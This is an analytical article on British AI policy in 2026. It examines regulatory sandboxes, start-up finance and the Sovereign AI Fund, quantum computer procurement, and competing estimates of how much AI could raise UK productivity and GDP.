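At the advisory AI Growth Lab that Reeves launched in June, regulators explain to law firms and technology companies how existing rules on matters such as confidentiality apply to their products. techUK gave the example of a tool that lets conveyancers, who handle property sales, find legal problems in a set of documents in minutes instead of hours. Applications were due to open later in the summer, and the government planned to extend the model to other sectors by the end of the year, but neither step is confirmed.

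An advisory lab cannot help when the law itself is the obstacle. If an Act requires a qualified person to carry out a check that software could do, regulators can explain the Act, but they cannot tell a company to ignore it. In *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*, the law firm RPC identified this weakness in earlier British schemes and noted that the EU requires AI test schemes of its own.

The stronger version would let the government suspend or change such a requirement temporarily. The UK government's guide for businesses, *Regulatory Sandboxes*, sets out the process. The government identifies a law that blocks a product and legislates for a trial, known as a regulatory sandbox. Businesses then apply, agree safeguards and test their products on real customers under supervision. If the results are good, ministers can ask Parliament to make the change permanent.

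This could take years. For example, if the powers became law in mid-2027 and a trial took six months to set up, a year to run, and six months to evaluate and turn into permanent law, other companies could not benefit until mid-2029. The delay has a purpose, because a rule that looks pointless to a software company may protect people.

The powers depend on the Regulating for Growth Bill, which the government included in its legislative programme, the King's Speech, in May. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) pointed out that the speech contained no bill devoted to AI. Hallas reports in *The King's Speech* that Startup Coalition's director listed the Regulating for Growth Bill among the bills founders should care about. In June Reeves promised that the business secretary would bring the legislation forward in the autumn.

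Healey kept the plan. In September he said the powers would be ready to use in 2027, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) suggested delivery robots and new medical treatments as possible uses. By early December, the bill's introduction to Parliament had not been confirmed. Healey's date is still possible, but the bill has to pass both Houses before ministers can set up the first trial.

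The Growth Labs will not solve the problem Ali and Walker wrote about. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, the business minister Blair McDougall told MPs in May that the government did not intend the Growth Lab powers to apply to intellectual property, which includes copyright. A start-up could therefore trial an AI medical device under relaxed rules, but it would still need a licence for the journals it trained the device on.

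### Does regulation hold firms back?

techUK calls uncertainty about policy and regulation one of the most-cited barriers to adoption, and Reeves named it as a barrier in June. But in the ONS's survey, firms cited regulation less often than cost, which was itself a barrier for only a small minority, so few can have been blaming regulation.

The survey probably misses some of the firms that regulation affects most, because it leaves out sectors such as finance and energy supply, which have strict rules on safety or customers' money. Demand for help is high at least in finance, where Reeves said the Financial Conduct Authority had received a record number of applications for the second round of its own AI sandbox. But firms may also apply because a place impresses investors.

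A survey of customers also misses products that never reached the market. If a start-up abandons an AI conveyancing tool because of a legal restriction, the solicitors who might have bought it will not report regulation as a barrier. They may instead say, as firms often do, that they have found no use for AI.

Some evidence suggests that small companies find rules especially burdensome. In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera (2026) cite survey figures showing that the smallest firms spend around eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. They argue that the accumulated burden can discourage innovation. But the figures cover regulation of every kind, so they do not show that AI rules in particular have stopped anyone from launching a product.

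Applications to the Growth Labs would provide better evidence. If many companies apply with a working product and can name the law that blocks it, the lobby will have a strong case that the ONS's survey misses a real barrier. If most only need a regulator to explain the existing rules, the advisory lab can help them without waiting for Parliament.

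## Finance and keeping growing companies in Britain

Barney Hussey-Yeo told City AM in March that the US had deeper pools of capital and better incentives for fast-growing firms, so technology founders expanded and listed their companies there. Without reform, he said, Britain would "continue to export the value it creates".

The government accepts much of this. The Sovereign AI Fund's strategy, *From investment to sovereignty* (Sovereign AI, 2026), says that British companies too often have to raise money abroad. Figures for 2026 suggest that a promising British AI company can raise very large sums, but that most of the money in the biggest deals is foreign.

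### How a company pays for growth

Suppose two university researchers start a company that makes software to spot faults in jet engines. They first sell a small part of the company to investors in a seed round, which pays for a working product. A Series A round might pay for the first sales staff, and Series B and C rounds for expansion into other countries. Eventually the early investors want to sell their shares, so the company either lists on a stock exchange, where the public can buy its shares, or is sold to a bigger firm.

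Each funding round leaves the founders with a smaller share. City AM reported in January that British universities take an average stake of 16.1% in companies based on their research. If the founders then sold a fifth of the company in each of four rounds, they would together keep about 34%. Startup Coalition wants a cap on university stakes because large stakes may put off later investors.

Dealroom's *UK Innovation Update H1 2026* (2026), produced with HSBC's bank for start-ups, sorts funding rounds by size because their names can be misleading. For example, Ineffable Intelligence, a London AI company, raised $1.1bn in April and called it a seed round.

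| Stage | Size of round | Raised by British start-ups, first half of 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Up to $15m | $1.7bn | 10% |
| Breakout | $15m to $100m | $3.8bn | 22% |
| Late | $100m to $250m | $2.9bn | 17% |
| Largest | Over $250m | $8.6bn | 51% |

British investors supplied 77% of the money at the seed stage but only 16% in rounds of more than $250m, or about $1.4bn of $8.6bn. The other 84% came from abroad, including 63% from the US. Dealroom treats the foreign share as a sign that the world's top investors are competing for British companies. Hussey-Yeo could use it to argue that British investors are too small or too cautious to back those companies, and both interpretations could be right.

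### Whether later-stage money is scarce

British AI start-ups raised $12.6bn in the first half of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. But 19 rounds of $100m or more accounted for $10bn of it, and four companies raised $6.4bn. The other 278 rounds raised about $2.6bn, an average of $9m each. That was still more than in the first half of 2025, when 297 rounds under $100m raised about $1.4bn.

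The funding shortage may be among mid-stage companies. In Dealroom's report, Adam Workman, head of investments at Oxford University Innovation, which helps turn the university's research into companies, compared the market to an hourglass because investors want very young companies with new science and established ones with strong revenue, while those in between find it harder to raise money. The number of British funding rounds across all industries fell from 1,127 to 837 in a year, while the amount raised doubled. A sound but unspectacular software company that needs $20m could struggle to raise it even in a record year.

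Hussey-Yeo was right about the American advantage. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *State of UK Deep Tech 2025* (2025) puts British investment per head in deep tech, meaning companies built on new science or engineering, at a little over a third of the American level. Britain still ranks third in the world for total venture investment in these companies since 2019, behind the US and China.

Reeves's claim that British AI start-ups raised £6bn in 2025 probably comes from HSBC and Dealroom's *UK Innovation 2025 Review* (Gregorowski, 2026), which put the total at $7.9bn, or about £6bn. That was a third of what all British start-ups raised. The figure covers money raised by companies based in Britain from any investor, including American funds. Dealroom's definition excludes loans and grants.

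A few companies also raised much of the £6bn. UKTN's *AI drives record share of UK venture capital investment* (2025) listed rounds of £440.8m for Isomorphic Labs, £184m for ElevenLabs and £146m for Synthesia. Together these rounds made up more than two-fifths of AI funding in the first half of 2025, as measured at the time. Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design medicines, came out of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. The £6bn is good evidence that investors like British AI companies, but it does not show that British finance can support them or that a typical start-up can raise money easily.

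### Listings and pension money

Hussey-Yeo's claim that the London Stock Exchange drives founders away is harder to test. Dealroom's report does not show how many companies listed in London in 2025 and 2026, how many chose New York, or how many were sold to foreign buyers, so the scale of the loss is unconfirmed.

Dealroom values Britain's "innovation economy" at $1.7tn, and about a quarter of that is Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, at $417bn. Arm's shares trade in New York, so investors buy and sell much of the value of Britain's technology industry abroad.

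Reeves's reforms to the listing rules should make it easier to join the London market, but they do not increase demand for shares there. For example, a company selling a tenth of its shares would raise £300m in New York if investors there valued it at £3bn, but only £240m in London if investors there valued it at £2.4bn. Few founders would accept £60m less in exchange for simpler listing rules.

Pension funds could be some of those missing buyers, and could also back companies before they list. Reeves said in July that her changes had led the largest pension funds to put an extra £10bn into private markets the year before. Insurers had invested £17bn of the £100bn they had promised to put into British assets.

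Neither figure shows that savings have reached AI companies. Private markets are investments that do not trade on an exchange, including property, infrastructure and loans as well as start-ups. Reeves did not say how much of the £10bn stayed in Britain, and some of the funds might have invested it without her changes. But if just 5% of the extra £10bn had gone to British AI companies, it would have matched the Sovereign AI Fund's original £500m.

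### What the Sovereign AI Fund has done

The fund began investing in April 2026. The UK government announced that it would take a stake in Callosum, which is building a new kind of AI infrastructure, and give six other start-ups time on public supercomputers. In return for the computing time, the fund got a right of first refusal on some later investments, giving it an early chance to buy shares if those companies do well.

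By June the fund had bought shares in three companies. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) named Ineffable Intelligence and Isomorphic Labs among the early investments. A fifth company followed on 30 July, ten days after the change of government, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. The fund continued after Healey arrived, announcing support for at least three more companies in November.

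The table covers seven of the companies, including Potential Sciences, whose backing appears in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026).

| Company | What it works on | When the fund backed it | Total raised in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | AI infrastructure | April | Not confirmed |
| Ineffable Intelligence | AI that discovers new knowledge | April | $1.1bn |
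| Isomorphic Labs | Designing medicines | May | $2.1bn |
| OLIX | AI chips | July | At least 100m, currency not confirmed |
| Potential Sciences | AI for chemistry and medicines | November | Not confirmed |
| Fractile | AI chips | November | Over £500m |
| Agon | Simulated battlefields for testing defence AI | November | $70m |

Fractile's funding round was as large as the whole fund at its launch. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) put the company's value at more than £5bn. The fund typically invests between £1m and £10m, according to DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* (2026). A £10m investment, the top of that range, would have made up less than 2% of Fractile's round and bought less than 0.2% of the company.

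The fund does not publish what it pays, which it says is normal for venture capital. So outsiders can't tell how much of the £500m it has spent or whether it got good terms. If it had invested £10m in each of eight companies, it would have used £80m. The fund also gives grants for datasets and automated laboratories. The International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026), an American government briefing, describes plans for a further grants programme of up to $215m, or about £160m. If ministers approve the programme, nearly a third of the original fund could go on grants instead of shares.

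These choices partly support the objection that private investors would have paid anyway. Fractile also attracted CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint, and a company that can raise over £500m does not depend on £10m from taxpayers. The government can reply that taxpayers will share in the profits if Fractile succeeds, but their share will be small because the stake is small. The fund could make more difference to a young company that needs computing time and cannot yet attract such investors.

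To qualify for the fund, a company needs a meaningful British presence, through its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large share of its staff. The published description does not require a London listing or British owners. A company could take the fund's money, raise the rest in California and list in New York, which is the path Hussey-Yeo described.

Sources disagree about how much Healey added to the fund in October. On the day of the Budget, Koopman reported an extra £60m, but in November the Cabinet Office put the increase at £140m, a figure *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (Wraight, 2026) repeated. The difference remains unexplained. The fund would have either £560m or £640m, only a little more than Fractile's round in both cases. Healey also widened the fund's remit to robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing.

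### Larger cheques and share options

The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, can invest on a larger scale. Reeves said in the Mais lecture that the government had put £5bn behind start-ups through the bank. In June she announced that it would commit £150m to a deep technology fund run by Playground Global, an American venture capital firm, to help AI hardware companies grow. As a cornerstone investor, the bank would make a large early commitment that may persuade others to invest.

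Playground's fund could fill more of the gap than the Sovereign AI Fund's small stakes, because it could lead funding rounds that British investors find too large. Backing an American firm is an odd way to reduce dependence on American finance, although it may bring experience and customers that a British firm lacks. The £150m is a commitment to the fund. Companies will receive money only as Playground chooses them, and the first investments are not confirmed.

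The bank had just made its largest direct investment, in Oxford Quantum Circuits, which raised $350m in June. The company's chief executive, Gerard Mullaly, told Dealroom that growing quantum companies were looking for larger pools of capital, "often in the US".

Reeves also widened the Enterprise Management Incentive scheme, a tax relief on share options, so that more growing companies could use it. An option lets an employee buy shares later at a price fixed now. If an engineer has options on 10,000 shares at £1 each and the shares rise to £6, the engineer can buy them and make £50,000, and would normally pay capital gains tax on the profit instead of the higher rates of income tax. This helps a start-up compete for staff with companies that pay more and may give the engineer a reason to stay, but the options are worth just as much if the company lists in New York.

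### The promise to buy quantum computers

In March Reeves pledged that the government would buy up to £1bn of quantum computers from the first British companies to make them successfully at commercial scale. Companies would be paid only if they built working machines, but the pledge is meant to help them before then, because they can tell private investors that a large buyer is waiting.

The terms of the scheme, called ProQure, are less certain than the pledge. The UK government's *Funding competition Contracts for Innovation* sets out these steps:

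1. Companies get up to £14m each to build and test prototypes, and must open a working machine to independent testers before July 2028.
2. Those that pass the assessments can apply for a second contract worth up to £75m, to show that they are ready to produce larger machines.
3. After 2030 the government plans a separate purchase of large machines. Companies from the earlier stages get no automatic right to take part.

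The first two contracts pay for research and development, so a company can receive up to £89m without selling the government a computer. The £1bn pays for finished machines, but the competition terms don't set a price or the number the government will buy. Investors could rely much more easily on a promise to buy two machines of a stated power at a stated price. Ministers may have good reason to wait, since nobody knows which design will work best.

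The first contracts came on 5 December. Eleven firms will share more than £140m, an average of about £13m each, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Britain's quantum pioneers backed to kickstart new era of reindustrialisation* (2026). They include Aegiq in Sheffield, which uses light, and Quantum Motion in London, which uses silicon.

Quantinuum (2026), whose shares trade on Nasdaq in New York, also won a contract. Foreign organisations can lead bids as long as they do most of the work in Britain. Sebastian Weidt of Universal Quantum, a Sussex company, had already complained that too much British quantum contract money goes abroad (Ingham, 2026, *Universal Quantum launches chip and calls for more UK quantum funding*). His company competes for such contracts, but his complaint is a fair test of Reeves's promise to buy from "UK companies", because the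 first contracts depend on where the work takes place rather than who owns the business.

### What Britain loses when a company leaves

Foreign investment does not necessarily move jobs abroad. It often pays the wages of engineers in London or Bristol, and DeepMind is still based in London more than a decade after Google bought it. Foreign owners do, however, receive a share of the profits. If American investors own 60% of a British AI company that makes a £100m profit in Britain, the whole £100m counts towards British GDP, but £60m goes to the Americans when the company pays it out. The risk to jobs grows if the new owners move research or senior managers closer to their own headquarters.

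None of this slows AI adoption much, since British firms can keep using a product after its maker lists or moves abroad. The main exception is a customer, such as a hospital or defence contractor, that needs a British supplier to keep legal control of its data. If an American company bought that supplier, the customer might have to find another.

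## How soon AI could raise productivity and growth

At the AI Adoption Summit in June 2026, Reeves said AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade, which could mean "up to £140 billion of additional economic output by 2035". The growth rates come from economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The £140bn is DSIT's estimate for 2030, not 2035. Extended to the end of the ten-year period, DSIT's method gives a figure almost three times as high. The OBR assumes an effect half the size of the OECD's lowest estimate.

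### Where the £140bn comes from

Compounded over ten years, extra growth of 0.4% a year would raise output per hour by 4.1%, and 1.3% a year would raise it by 13.8%. If hours worked stay the same, an economy of about £3 trillion would then produce roughly £120bn more a year at the lower rate and £410bn more at the higher one. Reeves's maximum of £140bn is therefore only slightly above the gain implied by the lowest rate she quoted.

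The main reason is that Reeves gave the date as 2035, while DSIT estimated a gain of £55bn to £140bn in 2030. DSIT published its calculations in January 2026, alongside its explanation of AI Skills Boost. The date is also 2030 in a ministerial answer from November 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, and in the UK Government response to the AI Champions, published on the day of the summit. Nobody has explained why Reeves said 2035, but someone probably attached the 2030 figure to the OECD's ten-year period.

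DSIT's assumptions about timing also keep the figure down. In its fastest scenario, the share of firms making serious use of AI rises from 5% in 2024 to 60% in 2034. DSIT assumed that the share grows by about 28% a year, so most of the increase comes late. By 2030 it is only 22%, or 37% of its final level. DSIT therefore counted 37% of the full ten-year gain of 13.5%, or 5%, and applied it to an economy it expected to be worth £2,840bn, which gives about £140bn.

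If productivity had instead grown at a steady 1.27% a year, the rate DSIT used for this scenario, the gain in 2030 would have been about £220bn. The late start is reasonable, since new technologies usually spread slowly at first. But it means a politician who quotes the 2030 figure for 2035 leaves out the years when most of the benefit arrives.

The method also errs slightly in the other direction by crediting AI with a gain from the 5% of firms that were already using it in 2024, although their output was already part of the economy. Counting only the firms that adopt later would lower the 2030 range to about £44bn to £120bn.

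### How the OECD model works

The model behind the growth rates is simple enough to work through by hand. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, multiplied three things:

Productivity gain = share of tasks AI can help with × increase in the share of firms using it × saving per task

The assumed saving is 30%, the average of the three most precise experimental results. Experiments have found gains ranging from about 14% in customer service to 56% in coding.

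Depending on how capable it is, AI could speed up between 50% and 80% of tasks in finance, IT and professional services, and about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. Britain does well in these projections because the five industries where AI can help most make up around 23% of its economy, compared with about 15% in Germany, Italy and Japan.

They counted a firm as having adopted AI only if it uses AI regularly in its main business, not if someone there occasionally drafts an email with it. They then considered three scenarios, in which AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, at the pace of computers and the internet, or as fast as mobile phones.

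The table shows how the parts combine. The shares of tasks are illustrative, chosen to give results close to the published ones. The adoption figures are those DSIT took from the OECD paper.

| Step | Slow adoption, basic AI | Fast adoption, more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can help with | 35% | 55% |
| Increase in share of firms using it, 2024 to 2034 | 25 points | 55 points |
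| Saving per task | 30% | 30% |
| Gain from the same staff and equipment | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Gain after firms invest more | 3.9% | 13.6% |
| Extra growth a year | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

The extra investment comes from firms buying more equipment, which becomes worthwhile when workers are more productive. *Miracle or Myth*, an earlier OECD paper on the US, estimated AI's effect at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year without this investment and 0.4 to 0.9 points with it. The table therefore multiplies the first gain by 1.5.

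On these figures, each additional percentage point of firms using AI in their main business is worth about £5bn to £7bn a year. This estimate is a better guide to what a government programme might achieve than the £140bn, which compares a Britain that adopts AI with one that doesn't, but much of that adoption would happen without any strategy. If policy raised that share of firms by two percentage points beyond what would have happened anyway, it could add perhaps £10bn to £15bn a year by 2034.

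The model's weakest input for Britain is the starting rate of AI adoption. British adoption statistics were too different from other countries' to use, so Filippucci and colleagues estimated a rate of about 5% from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. In June 2026 the ONS found that 3.5% of firms with ten or more staff used AI extensively. The definitions differ, but this evidence suggests Britain may be behind even the slow path, which would have taken it to about 7% by then. The share of firms using any AI is much higher, but it includes occasional use, which the model does not count.

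The 30% saving could also be too high for everyday work once the time staff spend checking the results is counted. If the true saving were 15%, every estimate in the table would halve.

### Why other estimates range so widely

The OBR is more cautious. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with Healey's Budget in October, forecasts that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term. It forecasts that productivity growth will reach 1.1% in 2031, so AI accounts for a little under a fifth of it. The OBR calls the scale and timing of any effect "highly uncertain".

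The OBR also has more reason than most to avoid optimism, because the chancellor sets taxes and spending by its forecasts. In November 2025 it calculated that productivity growth half a percentage point above its forecast would cut annual borrowing by about £50bn by 2030–31, while growth half a point below would add about £40bn. If the OBR adopted the OECD's middle estimate for Britain of about 1 percentage point a year, Healey would appear to have tens of billions of pounds more to spend, but would face a large shortfall if the growth didn't happen.

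The CBI's *The adoption decade*, written with Oliver Wyman, reviewed forecasts by official bodies, academics and think tanks, excluding organisations with an obvious commercial bias. It found that in common central scenarios, AI raises GDP by about 2% to 5% over five to ten years, with productivity growing 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points a year faster. The two ranges do not quite match, because an extra 0.1 points a year adds only about 1% in a decade, and reaching 5% in five years would take a full point a year. They are most consistent if the 2% to 5% gain, or £60bn to £150bn, comes after ten years. The review assumed no major shocks, such as a wave of job losses or a serious cyber attack.

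techUK uses a far larger number. techUK's *Agentic AI* says AI could raise GDP by £550bn by 2035. The figure comes from Public First's *Unlocking the UK’s AI Potential*, a study for Microsoft, which sells AI. A gain of that size is about 18% of the current economy and would need roughly 1.7 points of extra growth every year for a decade, more than the OECD's fastest scenario. Public First cited time savings of 20% to 30% on many tasks, no higher than the OECD's, so the gap probably comes from other benefits it included, such as less waste and bigger improvements among weaker workers. Microsoft's *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows* adds that slow adoption over five years could cost £150bn of the total.

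Public First also wrote a report for Google which estimated that AI could add as much as £400bn by 2030. The UK government (2025) quoted this figure in research on AI skills in November 2025. In the same month, a minister told the Lords that the gain in 2030 would be £55bn to £140bn.

Some of the largest headline figures are totals over several years. BCG's *The UK's 1 trillion AI opportunity methodology* uses a model similar to the OECD's and finds extra growth of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year. It converts this into a total gain of £400bn to £1 trillion over a decade. At 0.8 points a year, the gain in the tenth year alone would be about £250bn, so BCG's £1 trillion implies a much smaller effect than techUK's £550bn.

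The table puts the estimates on the same basis, assuming a £3 trillion economy and unchanged working hours. The gains are amounts of money for the tenth year alone, not totals over the decade.

| Estimate | Extra productivity growth a year | Gain in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| OBR, if its assumption held for ten years | 0.2 points | £60bn |
| CBI and Oliver Wyman | 0.1 to 0.5 points | £60bn to £150bn, from their GDP range |
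| BCG | 0.3 to 0.8 points | £90bn to £250bn |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 points | £120bn to £410bn |
| Public First for Microsoft | About 1.7 points, implied | £550bn |

Estimates from organisations that sell neither AI nor advice on it also vary widely. Filippucci and colleagues note that the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose framework they adapted, predicted only about 0.1 points a year. They compare their own top figure with the American boom that began in the mid-1990s, when computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 points a year to productivity growth. For the fastest scenario to happen, AI would have to add about as much in Britain every year for ten years.

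### What firms have seen so far

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Over the previous three years, 89% had seen no effect from AI on their firm's sales per employee, and more than 90% had seen none on employment. The executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

They expect a larger productivity gain over the next three years, averaging 1.4%. That is a little under 0.5 points a year, close to the bottom of the OECD's range. Americans expect the largest gain, 2.25%, so the average in the other three countries must be below 1.4%.

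Only part of this productivity gain would count as economic growth. The executives expect output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%, so nearly half of the gain would come from employing fewer people. In a £3 trillion economy, a 0.8% rise in output is worth £24bn. The economy would gain the rest only if the people who lost their jobs, or were never hired, found equally productive work elsewhere. American employees answered the same questions and expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%. They may be too hopeful, but executives know little about the jobs that new companies might create.

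British firms say AI is saving staff time, according to British Chambers of Commerce research covered on 3 December in Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). The Chambers asked for more government help with the cost, technical difficulty and staffing problems that stop smaller firms from using AI. Oliver Wyman's *How UK businesses can scale AI and boost productivity* cites government-sponsored research in which 35% of British adopters had used AI to offer new or improved products, but only 12% had seen a measurable rise in revenue.

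### Whether AI is already in the official figures

British productivity has been growing quickly. HM Treasury said in the Budget that growth exceeded 2% in 2025, and on the ONS's new measure output per hour rose by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If AI were the cause, productivity should have risen most in the industries that use it most. The OBR compared output per worker across industries, using tax records to count employees.

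| Industry | 2016 to 2019 | 2022 to late 2024 | Late 2024 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT, media and telecoms | 5.6% | 1.3% | 7.6% |
| Professional and technical services | 1.1% | −0.8% | 3.7% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.1% | −3.3% | 3.2% |
| Construction | 0.2% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Finance, including insurance | 2.5% | −3.9% | 0.3% |

The top two rows are consistent with an early AI effect, since these industries make AI or use a lot of it, but the other rows do not fit that pattern. Hotels and restaurants improved almost as much as professional services, with little obvious help from AI, while finance, one of the industries AI should help most, improved more slowly than it had before the pandemic. Output per worker can also rise because firms cut staff when labour becomes expensive. The OBR warns that figures for short periods are volatile, and it has not raised its forecast in response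 to these.

Productivity statistics are also too imprecise to reliably show an effect as small as the one the OBR assumes AI will have. When the ONS changed how it counts working hours, its estimate of average growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 rose from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. That revision is three times the size of the OBR's assumed AI effect. Growth in output per worker, which matters more for pay and tax revenue, hardly changed, rising from 0.6% to 0.7% a year.

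### Why gains arrive later than adoption

McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* lists gains from AI tools in controlled experiments, including call-centre staff who resolved 14% more problems an hour and developers who completed about 26% more tasks. A firm has to do much more to turn such gains into profit. If five people each save half an hour a day, the owner cannot cut a fraction of a job. The saved time becomes useful only when the firm takes on more work or combines jobs, and Suh and Oh's South Korean survey suggests that many workers have an easier day instead.

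Firms also have to spend time preparing. BCG lists reshaping workflows, retraining staff and reorganising processes as investments that must accompany AI. National accounts count buying a new coach as investment, but they mostly treat the weeks an office spends cleaning up its customer records as ordinary working time. Measured productivity can therefore fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

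Suppose a coach company's staff produce £50 of output per hour worked. In the first year they spend 5% of their hours moving bookings into a system that AI can use, and output per hour drops to £47.50. In the second year this preparation takes 2% of their hours and AI makes the remaining hours 4% more productive, so output per hour rises to about £51. By the third year the preparation is over, the gain from AI has grown to 8%, and output per hour reaches £54.

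In the first year, the company only appeared less productive because its measured output did not include the better booking system it built. Later, the accounts overstated its productivity because they left out the earlier work on that system.

The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI just because nine in ten executives have seen no effect, but it is a poor explanation for most British firms at the moment. A letting agency that uses a free chatbot to write adverts has not reorganised its work, so it has no dip to recover from and no large gain to expect. The theory can also be used as an excuse, because a firm at the bottom of the curve looks the same as one that has wasted its money. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow firms that reorganised around AI two or three years ago and see whether they are now more productive than similar firms that did not. The AI Economics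 Institute could do this if it had the data.

Gains also spread slowly between firms. If one accountancy practice halves the time it takes to prepare accounts, it may at first keep its prices the same and earn more. Clients benefit once competitors catch up and prices fall, and national productivity rises further as work moves from slow practices to fast ones. Filippucci and colleagues want governments to make it easier for workers and capital to move between industries, because otherwise rapid gains in one part of the economy may do little for the whole.

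### What faster progress in AI would change

The OECD's estimates rate tasks by what language models could do in 2023, alone or with additional software built around them, so they already look dated in that respect. Reeves said in June 2026 that the OECD "now estimates" these gains, but the paper had come out a year earlier. Since then, AI agents have begun to carry out whole tasks, and some of the programmers METR studied went from slower with AI to faster within about a year.

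More capable AI raises two of the three numbers in the model. If it could help with 70% of tasks instead of 35%, and saved 50% of the time on each instead of 30%, the ten-year gain in the earlier example would rise from 3.9% to about 13%, even with slow adoption. The model also excludes completely new products and faster scientific research, which Reeves had in mind when she called AI an invention in the method of invention. The CBI thinks a significant share of long-run growth will come from new products, services and markets, although it could not quantify them.

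Better AI might also shorten the preparation. The coach company spends its first year tidying records because its software needs them in a standard form. An agent that could reliably read old emails and handwritten notes would avoid much of that work and make the dip in the J-curve shallower.

But better AI does not help firms that don't use it. If the share of firms making serious use of AI rose by 10 percentage points rather than 25, the much more capable AI in this example would add about 5% over ten years instead of 13%. Rapid change can also slow adoption. Katie Gallagher heard from technology companies that were putting off large purchases because they feared choosing the wrong tool. A firm that rebuilds its work around one generation of AI may have to do so again for the next, and go through a second dip before it has made up for the first.

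These estimates are therefore more likely to understate what AI could do than how British firms will use it. This makes a much larger gain after ten years more plausible than it was in 2025, but barely changes the outlook for 2027.

### One, five and ten years

The gains below are increases in yearly output compared with a Britain in which AI had no further effect, counting from the end of 2026. They are rough ranges based on the estimates above and assume that people who lose work to AI find other jobs.

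| By the end of | What could show up | Possible gain in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Time savings, more output in software and professional firms, spending on data centres | Up to about 0.3%, or £9bn |
| 2031 | Higher output per worker in industries that have reorganised, lower prices for some services | About 1% to 5%, or £30bn to £150bn |
| 2036 | Effects across most industries, new products, results from faster research | About 2% to 14%, or £60bn to £410bn |

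Within a year, AI's most visible contribution to growth is likely to be data centre construction. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if no one ever uses it, but chips bought from abroad do not. In the CBI's lowest scenario for Europe, firms import most of the equipment, foreign owners take the profits, and AI adds at most 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Any gain from firms using AI would be hard to distinguish from other changes in the economy, so weak growth in 2027 would be almost no evidence about AI's effect. The OBR expects GDP growth to slow to about 1% that year because of higher energy prices and interest rates, and underlying productivity growth to slow to 0.7%.

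Five years is long enough for a firm to reorganise and recover from the dip in productivity. It is also the period over which forecasters disagree most sharply. Even if the OBR's 0.2 points a year applied in full from 2027, AI would have added only 1%, or £30bn, to output by 2031. DSIT's lowest figure, for a year earlier, is £55bn. The lower half of the range looks more likely, because so few British firms use AI extensively. The share that do was 3.5% in June 2026. It would have to reach about 15% by 2030 to match DSIT's slow path, and 22% to match the fast one. Even the slow path therefore requires the share to quadruple in about four years. That is possible, since the share of firms using any AI doubled in the two years to September 2026, according to ONS figures cited by the OBR, but changing how a firm works takes longer than starting to use a chatbot.

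The range of estimates after ten years is too wide to base a budget on. The top of the range assumes that AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did, although phones were useful as soon as people bought them. It also assumes that British firms keep their access to the best models, most of which are foreign. The IMF warns that even moderate disruption to that access could greatly reduce output, and sees investment in British AI partly as insurance against it. Firms would lose more from such a disruption the more they had reorganised their work around AI.
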